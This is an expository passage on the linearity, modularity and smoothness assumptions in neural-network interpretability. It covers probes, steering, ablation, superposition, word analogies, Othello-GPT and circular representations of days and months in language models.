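# Linearity, modularity and smoothness: three assumptions in the interpretability of neural networks, and where they fail

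## The three assumptions and where they came from

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, by examining the numbers inside it. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of weights until the network predicts its training data well. Training doesn't produce any documentation of what those weights do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how such models learn, but not what they learn.

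To make progress, researchers make assumptions about how a network's numbers are organised. Linearity is the assumption that concepts are directions in the space of the network's internal states. Modularity is the assumption that separable parts of the network perform different functions. Smoothness is the assumption that small changes have small, predictable effects, both in a trained network and during training.

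Researchers rely on these assumptions more often than they state them. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note that the core assumptions of interpretability often stay implicit, and hope that a mathematical theory of training will show where those assumptions hold. The existing lists are incomplete. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) write that the field mainly assumes that features are the basic unit of analysis, that weights connect features into circuits, and that both recur across models. Barez and colleagues discuss four core hypotheses, including linear representation. Neither list includes smoothness, although many commonly used methods depend on it.

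### One sentence in a transformer

Take the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet". A good next word is "are"; "is" would be a mistake, because the verb has to agree with "keys" and not with the nearer noun. A transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each one. Every position in the sentence then has its own running vector, the residual stream, which each layer of the network reads from and adds to:

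h_new = h + attention(h) + MLP(h + attention(h))

An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer for one position, such as the state of the stream at "cabinet" after the fifth layer.

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. At "cabinet", a head computes a weight for each position up to that point and adds a weighted sum of information from those positions to the stream. If the weight on "keys" is high, the information that the subject is plural arrives at "cabinet", where the model needs it to predict the verb. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Heads and MLP blocks are the network's components. After the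 last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at "cabinet" into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the logits into probabilities.

Since every component adds its output to the stream, the final vector equals the initial one plus the sum of everything the components wrote along the way. (Transformers also normalise the stream at each layer. Barez and colleagues leave this out of the formula, because for a fixed input it comes close to a rescaling.)

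A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the subject being plural. To look for this feature, researchers can train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to tell singular subjects from plural ones using activations at "cabinet" from thousands of sentences. They can also subtract the average singular activation from the average plural one, add the resulting steering vector while the model processes "The key to the cabinet", and see whether "are" becomes more likely. In an ablation, they set a head's output to zero or to its average and check whether the verb still agrees with the subject. In activation patching, they run the model on both sentences, copy an activation from the run with "keys" into the run with "key", and measure how much the output changes. Patching every component of a large model takes many runs, so attribution patching estimates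 the results from a gradient instead. If these methods point to a few heads and MLP blocks that together carry the subject's number to the verb, that subgraph of the network is a circuit.

### The assumptions in words and symbols

Linearity says that an activation h is roughly a baseline plus a sum of feature directions:

h ≈ b + Σ aᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a fixed direction of length one, and aᵢ is the strength of feature i for a given input. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which theorists have since formalized more strictly. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which a direction is the best representation of every concept, from a weak form, in which this is true of only some concepts. They see support for the weak form and substantial evidence that not everything is represented linearly. One kind of exception is a feature whose values lie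 along a manifold (a curve or curved surface) in activation space.

The sum can have more terms than h has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, and language models appear to represent many more than n features. On the superposition hypothesis they manage this with directions that are nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal. The price is interference. Someone who measures feature j by projecting onto its direction obtains

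dⱼ·(h − b) ≈ aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(dᵢ·dⱼ), summed over all i other than j,

and the second term is error. Suppose that every other direction overlaps with dⱼ by 0.05, with random sign, and that active features have strength 1. With twenty others active, the error is typically about 0.2. With a thousand it is about 1.6, and feature j drowns. Superposition therefore needs sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, the usual sign of it, can arise without it.

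For modularity, let Δ_A(M) be the drop in a network's score on function A when researchers ablate a part M. The assumption is that for a function A there is some M, much smaller than the whole network, such that

Δ_A(M) is large and Δ_B(M) ≈ 0

for other functions B. In the example, removing M would ruin subject-verb agreement and leave, say, the recall of capital cities alone. The architecture makes this look easier than it is. Each component contributes its own term to the residual stream, so a researcher can delete one term cleanly. But every later component then computes its output from an altered stream, and the remaining terms change too. Nor is it obvious which parts to try. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that neurons, parameters and attention heads often fail to map cleanly onto functional roles, so a module, if there is one, may be a scattered set of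 weights or a group of directions that no wiring diagram shows.

Smoothness says that for an output f

f(h + δ) ≈ f(h) + ∇f(h)·δ

for the changes δ that researchers make. The gradient ∇f(h) gives the rate at which f changes with each coordinate of h. Any differentiable function obeys the formula if δ is tiny enough, so the whole content of the assumption lies in the words after it. Patches and steering vectors are often large. Suppose the model is choosing between "is" and "are", and the logit of "are" is 4 lower. The probability of "are" is then 1.8%. A steering vector that moves the difference by 8 raises it to 98.2%, while the gradient at the starting point predicts 15.9%. Yet if the vector moves the logits in proportion to its length, the same experiment is perfectly linear when measured in logits. The choice of metric can produce a failure of smoothness or hide one. A stronger departure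 would be an activation plateau, a region of activation space in which the output barely changes, bounded by a zone in which it changes sharply.

Applied to training, the smoothness assumption is that a network's internal structure changes as gradually as its weights do. Gradient descent updates the weights θ in small steps, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ), where L is the loss on the training data and η is a small step size. But the structure need not change gradually as a result, just as water that cools steadily need not freeze steadily. Researchers use the physics term phase transition for a large change in structure or behaviour within a short stretch of training.

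### A linear code and a linear response

People often conflate two claims when they call a network "linear". The first is that activations are sums of feature directions. The second is that changing an activation along a direction changes the output in proportion. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) makes a similar distinction between linear structure as measurement, which probes test, and as intervention, which steering tests. Barez and colleagues include both in their definition of the linear representation hypothesis, in which projecting onto a direction measures the feature and adding the direction influences behaviour.

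Neither claim implies the other. Suppose the plural feature has a direction d, and a later component computes max(0, d·h − 5). The code is linear, but raising the feature from 0 to 4 does nothing, while raising it from 6 to 10 has a large effect. A researcher who steered with strength 3 would wrongly conclude that d has nothing to do with the verb. For the reverse case, suppose a network places the hours of the day around a circle, at coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). The code is curved, because no single direction stands for the hour. But a component that measures only how close the time is to noon can compute this as a weighted sum of the two coordinates, so its response to changes in them is linear.

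A failed steering experiment is weak evidence against linear features, and a successful probe is weak evidence about what an intervention will do. This report uses "linearity" for the claim about how a network encodes features, and treats the claim about how the network responds to interventions as part of smoothness.

### Statistics

The formula for linear features has the same form as a regression equation, y = β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ + ε, in which each coefficient βⱼ gives the change in y for a one-unit increase in xⱼ when the other variables are held fixed. All three assumptions hold in this equation by construction, because effects add up, each term is separate from the others, and every slope is constant. In interpretability, a linear probe is often just a logistic regression from activations to a label, and attribution patching treats the network as if it had a regression slope at each activation.

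Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, uses the same equation to contrast ordinary least-squares models with deep networks. Nearly every term in a least-squares model stands for some aspect of the thing being studied. Duede argues that the available evidence does not warrant a general belief that a deep network's units, layers and weights stand for parts of the world in this way, and that scientists should treat such a network as a highly idealised model. He grants that activation patterns can represent in the functional sense, by having identifiable effects on behaviour, and most interpretability experiments need only this kind of representation.

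Psychologists developed factor analysis in the early twentieth century to explain the correlations among many test scores by a few unobserved factors, each with a fixed pattern of influence on the scores. Principal component analysis, from the same period, finds the orthogonal directions along which data vary most. Barez and colleagues note that Jeffrey Elman applied it to the hidden states of a small recurrent network as early as 1991, to track how they changed as the network processed a sentence word by word. Researchers still use the method to find candidate directions, but it cannot recover features in superposition because it returns only orthogonal directions, and therefore no more of them than there are dimensions.

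The method brought an old difficulty with it. In factor analysis, one can rotate the factors and fit the data equally well, so the names psychologists give them rest partly on convention. The residual stream has a similar problem because no operation in it singles out particular axes. Some methods use sparsity to choose among the possible decompositions, but Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that even these methods do not yield a unique decomposition.

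### Neuroscience

Artificial networks took their basic unit from neuroscience. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, describe it as a linear-nonlinear unit, in which a neuron adds up its inputs with fixed weights and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as a threshold. They call this a provisional abstraction that fits neurons in the visual system to some level of accuracy. The linearity assumption already holds for only part of this unit, since the function applied to the sum is nonlinear.

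Physiologists who recorded from single neurons found cells that responded to an oriented bar or to a face. This encouraged the idea of the gnostic cell, a neuron that fires for only one concept, such as one's grandmother. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, see the same idea in the practice of searching for the inputs that most excite a single artificial neuron. Neuroscientists later turned to population codes, in which many cells carry information jointly. Hu and colleagues cite a study of the prefrontal cortex in which experimenters could still decode task variables from the population after excluding the individually selective neurons. Interpretability researchers made a similar shift, from studying single neurons to studying directions across many of them.

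Sparse coding gave that search for directions its method. Horace Barlow and others proposed that the brain represents a scene with a few active signals out of a large repertoire. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned such a repertoire from natural images, and its elements resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. The sparse autoencoder applies this to activations. It rewrites h as Dz, where the columns of D are the directions of a large dictionary and z has few nonzero entries, and its training minimises

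‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises the total activity in z. Older methods searched for a new z for each signal, which is too slow for language models, so the autoencoder learns an encoder that computes z in one pass. This procedure returns a dictionary of directions whatever the data look like, so getting one is not evidence for linearity. The evidence has to come from how well the directions reconstruct activations and what happens when researchers change them.

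Ablation comes from the lesion study, in which a neurologist infers what a brain region does from what patients lose when it is damaged. A single lesion is weak evidence, because if a patient fails at task A but manages task B, A may be the harder task, and damage anywhere might have had the same result. Researchers therefore require a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs A and spares B, and another does the reverse. In the textbook case, damage to Broca's area in the left frontal lobe makes speech halting but largely spares comprehension, while damage to Wernicke's area, further back, impairs comprehension but leaves speech fluent. Interpretability researchers have adapted this test to networks and turned it into a numerical index.

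Neuroscience also gives reasons for caution about both decoding and lesioning. Decoding shows what information is present, but that information may not guide behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which experimenters could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised objects. Lesions can also mislead. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, while permanently lesioning the region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream, so its immediate effect overstates what the region itself contributes. Ablating part of a neural network is a sudden silencing of this kind, so it can overstate that part's contribution in the same way.

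### Computer science

Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave a general reason to expect separable parts. He argued that many complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that interactions within each subsystem are dense and fast, while those between subsystems are weaker and slower. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles. Temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. Over a short period one can study a room by itself, and over a long one the other rooms matter only through their average temperature. Researchers looking for circuits similarly hope that most of the interactions in a small subgraph are internal, and that its interactions with the rest of the network are simple enough to summarise. Simon also warned that if there are important complex systems that are not hierarchic, they may largely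 escape our understanding, because following them would take more memory and calculation than we have. Modules may therefore be overrepresented among published findings because they are what people are able to find.

David Parnas turned modularity into a rule of software design. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), he compared two ways of dividing up a program that builds an index. When each module was a step in the processing, a change in how the program stored its text affected nearly every module. When each module instead hid one design decision behind an interface, the same change affected only one. Activation patching depends on a comparable property, because the researcher replaces the activations at one point in a network and assumes that everything downstream will treat the new ones as ordinary input. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims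 in interpretability, says the method also assumes that the patched components account for all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the metric reflects the property of interest. Programmers can design a system to satisfy the first two assumptions, but there is no obvious reason why gradient descent would produce modules with such interfaces.

Mechanistic interpretability also takes the name of its goal from computing. Davies and Khakzar quote a common definition of the field as reverse engineering a network as one might reverse engineer a compiled program, working back from machine code to something a programmer could have written. Circuit discovery follows this analogy most closely. It had a forerunner in the 1990s, when researchers extracted finite-state automata (simple machines that step between a fixed set of states) from small recurrent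 networks. The analogy supports the modularity assumption, since most programs have modules. It doesn't support smoothness, because changing one bit of a compiled program may have no effect on how it runs or may make it crash.

### The direct-fit view

An opposing tradition doubts that there is a program to recover. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) disputes a commitment of experimental neuroscience: that one can break neural computation down into a few human-interpretable features, manipulate each in isolation, and reassemble them into an understanding of the whole. Hasson and colleagues argue that brains and artificial networks both have enormous numbers of adjustable parameters and fit them directly to dense samples of the world, much as evolution fits organisms to a niche without any understanding of rules. Such a system generalises by interpolating between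 similar cases it has already seen, and fails on cases outside the range of its training data. Their example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network with 140 million parameters that learned from 200 million images of 8 million people. It recognises new faces almost perfectly, but they expect the same network to do badly on East Asian faces if its training set leaves them out. They also caution that any tidy structure in its 128-dimensional space of identities may reflect the structure of faces in the world rather than a property of the network. Later research on vision has used this view, for instance *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*. The view seriously challenges the idea that features and modules must have human names. However, interpolation may still leave readable structure behind, and Hasson and colleagues allow that language models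 may implicitly learn some syntax and that current models fall short on some high-level cognitive tasks. Of the three assumptions, smoothness is the most compatible with their account, because interpolation works best where similar inputs call for similar outputs, and they say that a smooth, continuous, low-dimensional manifold may make learning easier.

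## Word analogies and Othello boards: the case for linear features

Researchers found directions in word embeddings before they looked for them in transformers. A word embedding gives every word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, computed from how often words occur near each other in a large body of text. Word2Vec and GloVe, the best-known methods, work from running text and never see a list of analogies. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues nevertheless found that arithmetic on such vectors can solve them:

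king − man + woman ≈ queen

This rearranges to king − man ≈ queen − woman. The vector from commoner to royal is about the same for men as for women, so the four word vectors roughly form a parallelogram. They would show this pattern if each were a sum of feature directions, with one direction for royalty and another for gender.

### How far the analogies go

To test an embedding, researchers ask "a is to b as c is to what?", compute b − a + c, and look for the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result. GloVe scored 75% on the first tests of this kind, but Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that it scored below 30% on a larger set called BATS. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built BATS because the standard test was unbalanced.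 Countries and their capitals made up 56.72% of its questions about meaning. BATS has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, for a total of 99,200 questions. The GloVe model they trained scored 80.4% on the old test and 28.5% on BATS.

Accuracy on individual relations varied widely around the average. A second model of theirs, which compresses a table of word co-occurrences, reached 77% on capitals and 71% on regular plurals, but 25% on male and female pairs such as actor and actress, the relation behind the famous example. It scored 0% on animals and their shelters (fox and den).

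The scoring rule inflates even the good results, because the search skips the three words in the question. *Rotate King to get Queen* (2019) notes that the nearest vector should be "queen" if one excludes those words. If king − man + woman lands next to "king", and "queen" is the closest word left, the test counts a success that reflects only the similarity of "king" and "queen". Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, makes the more general criticism that the method confuses consistent offsets with the layout of each word's neighbourhood. Rogers, Drozd and Li, in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, also find that the method depends on how similar the vectors are to begin with, and argue against using it as a benchmark. Even a real success doesn't show that addition is the right operation, since, according to *Rotate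 King to get Queen*, rotating a vector can represent a word relation equally well.

A failed analogy test is also ambiguous. As Gladkova and colleagues say, the embedding may not contain the relation, or it may contain it in a form that subtraction doesn't recover.

So some parallelograms are real and many are missing. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer a theory of where the real ones come from. Suppose that each word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes (royal, female, plural and so on), coded as +1 or −1, and that each attribute influences the neighbouring words independently of the others. The ratio by which two words co-occur more often than chance is then a product with one factor per attribute. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Since each attribute has only two values, its term in the sum must have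 the form

δ + η(a + b) + γab

where a and b are the two words' values for that attribute. A table of such sums has rank at most d + 1, and the vectors that reproduce it are a constant plus one fixed vector per attribute. In this model the parallelograms are exact.

GloVe fits logarithms of this kind. If one fits the raw ratios instead, products of attributes appear as the embedding gets more dimensions, and the analogies get worse. Korchinski and colleagues find that the logarithm also does better on Wikipedia text. Their model also accounts for an odd earlier result, that the analogies survive when experimenters delete from the corpus every co-occurrence of pairs such as king and queen. Gender affects how a word co-occurs with thousands of others, so deleting a few entries has little effect. The theory would also explain the failures, since a fox and a den don't differ by a single attribute.

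### Othello-GPT

A word embedding gives a word the same vector every time, whereas a transformer computes its activations from the context. A harder test of linearity is therefore a feature that the network has to compute. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied such a feature in *Emergent World Representations*, using the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour, so one has to follow the whole game to know what is on a square.

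Li and colleagues trained a transformer with 8 layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no description of the board or the rules. The network's top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. They also chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained a copy without any games that began with it. That copy made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so the network can't simply have memorised sequences.

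They then trained probes to read each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, little better than the 26.7% error of the best linear probe on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong after the seventh layer, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network never got below 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but non-linearly.

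In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). They reported the accuracies below, with layers numbered from 0 to 7.

| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
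| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

Some algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when the product m·t is +1, so it is black when (m, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and white when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Any weighted sum w₁m + w₂t + c has the same average, c, over the two black cases as over the two white ones, so no cutoff can separate them. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. The linear probe for colours reached 75% accuracy largely because it could still detect which squares were empty, and guessing each square's most common state already gives 61.8%.

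Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these directions. They added the "mine" direction for one square to the residual stream and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, this left an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the intervention. Li and colleagues had needed repeated gradient steps on the activations to get a similar result (0.12). Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors. The interventions worked only when applied at enough layers. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to every second move, some to the current player's and others to the opponent's, which suggests how the network computes "mine" and "yours".

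The result seems to hold across networks. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer version. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision.

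The network's representation of the board explains only part of how it plays. From about the thirtieth move on, the network often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suspect a second, simpler circuit for endgames, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Steering with the board directions still works in endgames, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so the network still uses those directions.

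Here the apparent non-linearity came from the researchers' choice of feature. Black and white are natural labels for someone watching the game, but a network that predicts legal moves only needs to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues call this danger "projecting our preconceptions".

### More features than dimensions

Othello-GPT has 512 dimensions for 64 squares, so it has room to spare. A language model presumably has far more features than dimensions and would have to store them in superposition. The smallest interesting example has three features in a plane. Give them unit vectors at 120° to one another. The dot product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, projecting onto the three directions gives

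(1, −0.5, −0.5)

The two negative numbers are interference. A ReLU, or any threshold at zero, removes them and leaves (1, 0, 0), which is correct.

With features 1 and 2 both active, the projections are (0.5, 0.5, −1). After the threshold, the correct two features remain at half their strength. If feature 2 has strength 0.4, the projections are (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) and the threshold removes feature 2. With all three active at full strength, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, as it would be if none were active.

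This example encodes features linearly but needs a nonlinear step to read them out cleanly. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors. Linear accessibility means that, for each feature, a dot product with some probe vector recovers the feature's strength to within a small error ε. They then ask how many dimensions d a layer needs to hold m features when at most k are active at once.

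If any decoding method is allowed, classical results on compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) show that representing m features, with k active at once, takes on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. The decoder searches all the combinations of features that could have produced the activation and picks the one with the smallest total strength. If the decoder must be linear, Garg and colleagues prove that order k² log m is enough and that order (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is necessary. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but a linear decoder needs many more dimensions when many features are active at once. Going from 10 active features to 100 multiplies the required dimensions by roughly 10 with the best decoder and by roughly 100 with a linear one, ignoring logarithmic factors.

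The sufficiency proof uses random feature vectors with enough dimensions that no two overlap by more than ε/k. At most k features are active, so the total interference stays below ε. For a million features, 10 active at once and an error below 0.5, this construction takes about 22,000 dimensions, more than many language models have. It needs that many because the bound must hold for every possible combination of active features, including those in which all the interference has the same sign. In 4,096 dimensions, random directions overlap by about 0.016, and with random signs, ten active features of strength 1 disturb a given readout by only about 0.05. Linear readout may therefore work well on typical inputs but fail on those where the interference adds up, unless later layers correct the errors.

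Adding a bias and an activation function to the linear readout barely raises the capacity, so the threshold that worked for the triangle does not help much in general. The vector that represents a feature can also differ from the vector used to read it. For example, suppose "cat" = (1, 0) and "happy" = (0.6, 0.8). These vectors overlap heavily, but the probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) still read both features without error, because each probe is orthogonal to the other feature's vector. An accurate probe is therefore not necessarily the right vector to steer with, and two similar directions need not represent similar concepts. The distinction between representing and reading vectors disappears only if all of them have length close to 1.

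These results remove one objection to linear features, that a few thousand dimensions couldn't hold enough of them.

### Strong, weak and causal versions

Lee and colleagues counted 16 papers containing the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" up to the end of 2023, and 612 by December 2025. Researchers use the phrase for different claims. The strong version, that all features are directions, is false as stated, because several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is harder to test.

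A third version is about causes. Park and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues review, start from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as king and queen. They ask whether the vector differences for all such pairs lie in one shared subspace, whether a linear probe can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector can change it. They show that these three notions of linearity coincide under a suitable inner product, a way of measuring lengths and angles. They also report that concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal under this inner product. The second finding is now somewhat less persuasive, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway.

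Lee and colleagues think much of the literature runs together a feature's being readable and its being used. They propose that every claim name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset, and say which of the two it is about. A feature y is linearly readable from the activation h at that layer if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that

average of loss(W·h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

over inputs x from the dataset, for a tolerance ε fixed in advance. The network uses the feature if a specified change to h produces the corresponding change in the output. "Mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT pass both tests. The example also shows why the dataset belongs on the list. If one kept only positions with black to move, "black" and "mine" would be the same label, and a linear probe for black discs should succeed in a network where it otherwise fails.

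They also object that nobody can falsify the weak version, which claims only that some features are directions. If a feature turns out not to be a direction, defenders can reply that it was never among the "some". This is correct, but it holds for any claim that something exists, and a single confirmed case proves such a claim. Othello-GPT provides one, so the weak version is true. It is also close to useless, because someone who wants to build a probe for deception needs to know whether deception is a direction, and a result about board squares doesn't establish that.

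The proposed format fixes this by making each claim narrow enough to be shown false. But it leaves researchers free to choose the feature, and the Othello-GPT work could be read as saving the linear hypothesis by relabelling, since researchers found another feature for which it held after it failed for colours. With enough freedom to relabel, any representation can be described as linear. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. It can be called a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and squared distance is a quantity that Newton's law of gravity uses.

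The relabelling in Othello is justified because the new labels have properties we wouldn't expect from labels invented only to fit the activations. They come straight from the rules of the game, they gave directions that steer the network's moves, and they match attention heads that attend to every other move.

The published record is a poor guide to how many of a network's features are linear. *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, a forum post that its author calls speculative, collects circumstantial evidence: linear probes work fairly well, erasing a linear subspace can often delete a concept, and averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models can give a working model. An estimate in the comments, offered as "completely uncalibrated", is that feature representations are 90% linear. The best objection to this evidence, which the post also includes, is that researchers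 who can only recognise linear features will find those and miss any others. This objection doesn't apply to Othello-GPT's representation of the board, because researchers had tried a more flexible probe on the same activations and it did no better than the linear probe with the right labels. Researchers have made that comparison for few other features.

### Why networks might encode features as directions

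The firmest theory concerns the last layer. Each token's logit is the dot product of the final activation h with a fixed vector u, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum. In the ratio of two probabilities the sum cancels:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(u_queen − u_king)

The log-odds between two tokens are linear in the network's final activation, whatever the earlier layers do. If contexts that favour "queen" over "king" also favour "woman" over "man" to a similar degree, the two difference vectors must act alike on those activations, which gives something like a gender direction. According to Lee and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues also show that softmax with cross-entropy, the standard training loss, promotes linear structure in the final layer. But the formula involves only the final activation, so the proofs don't apply to earlier layers.

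The clearest evidence comes from those other layers. Probing and steering for sentiment and political perspective work best in the middle of the network. A study of six traits, including sycophancy and truthfulness, got its best results at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Most of the non-linear representations that Lee and colleagues list come from the last layer, where theory predicts linear ones. Lee and colleagues call this an open problem.

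There are informal reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions in their middle layers. A neuron in an MLP block starts by taking a weighted sum of its input, so it can pick up a linear feature in one step but would need extra computation for anything else. A commenter on the forum post adds an argument from superposition. If interference adds 0.2 to a measurement, a next layer that reads the feature linearly has an error of 0.2 whatever the feature's strength. One that reads the square has an error of 0.44 at strength 1 and 1.24 at strength 3. Linear codes would then be more robust to interference. The commenter suspects this could be proved but doesn't know of a proof.

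Whether a model stores a relation linearly also seems to depend on its training data. Merullo and colleagues studied facts that link a subject to an object, such as a country to its capital, in the language models GPT-J and OLMo. They tested whether one matrix and one constant vector could turn the model's activation for any subject into its activation for the object. (A word-analogy offset is the special case in which the matrix leaves the activation unchanged.) This worked for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training text, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found the same contrast between capitals and chief executives, even though the models had learned both relations well. A model can therefore recall a fact without storing the relation linearly.

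This seems to conflict with the finding that word analogies survive when the word pairs they connect are deleted, but the two may be compatible. Gender affects which words appear near a given word throughout the corpus, so the analogy doesn't depend on the pair itself, while the link between a company and its chief executive may appear only where the two names occur together. It is still unclear whether frequent co-occurrence causes the linear form or only accompanies something else that does. Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet predict which features of a given model will be linear.

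## Days of the week, numbers and line breaks: features that lie on curves

The days of the week form a cycle, and a single direction can't represent a cycle. Suppose a network stored each day as a point on a line and moved forward one day by adding a fixed amount s. Seven days after Monday is Monday again, so 7s = 0 and all seven days sit at the same point. Unequal steps don't solve the problem, because every day has two neighbours in the calendar but the day at each end of the line has only one. In the usual order, Sunday is as far from Monday as possible, and moving it next to Monday separates it from Saturday.

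In a plane this is easy. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and put day k at

(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

Each day is 51.4° further round the circle than the last. Sunday is at 308.6°, so one more step completes the circle and returns to Monday. Adding angles gives the day four days after Friday. Friday is at 205.7° and four days are another 205.7°, which makes 411.4°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 51.4°, which is Tuesday.

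### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They grouped directions that were close to each other in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders, then rebuilt the activations from each group alone and plotted the result. In GPT-2 small, the plot of one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

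Two coordinates on one plot could be two ordinary features. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent (their example is latitude and longitude) or never active together (breeds of dog). A circle meets this definition because the first coordinate determines the second except for its sign. Real activations meet it only to a degree, so the researchers scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on how closely they met it. Days of the week ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th.

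They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 day problems and 125 of 144 month problems right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, even though it has the circles too.

They trained a linear probe to map the activation at the day's token onto the circle. They then changed the activation's position in the circle's plane to the point for a different day, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. They calculated the new point from the formula for the circle, not from another run of the model. In early layers of Mistral and Llama, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The two coordinates in the plane therefore carried most of the information about the day that later layers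 used.

An earlier version of the paper had the title *Not all language model features are linear*, and it started an argument about the last word. A circle lies in a plane, and a plane is a linear subspace. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, and others separated two claims that the linear representation hypothesis had run together: that each feature is a single direction, and that an activation is a sum of its features' contributions. The circle contradicts only the first. Engels and colleagues agree, and they propose a version of the sum that allows for features with several dimensions:

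h ≈ b + Σ Vᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is a short list of coordinates, and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ span the feature's subspace. A day of the week has two coordinates. For an ordinary feature, which has only one coordinate, this reduces to the old formula.

This reply keeps the additive part of the hypothesis but weakens it. Every set of activations lies in some linear subspace, if only the whole space, so the claim is informative only when the subspace is small. Even then, knowing the subspace isn't enough to know where in it the values lie.

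### Storing a day and calculating with it

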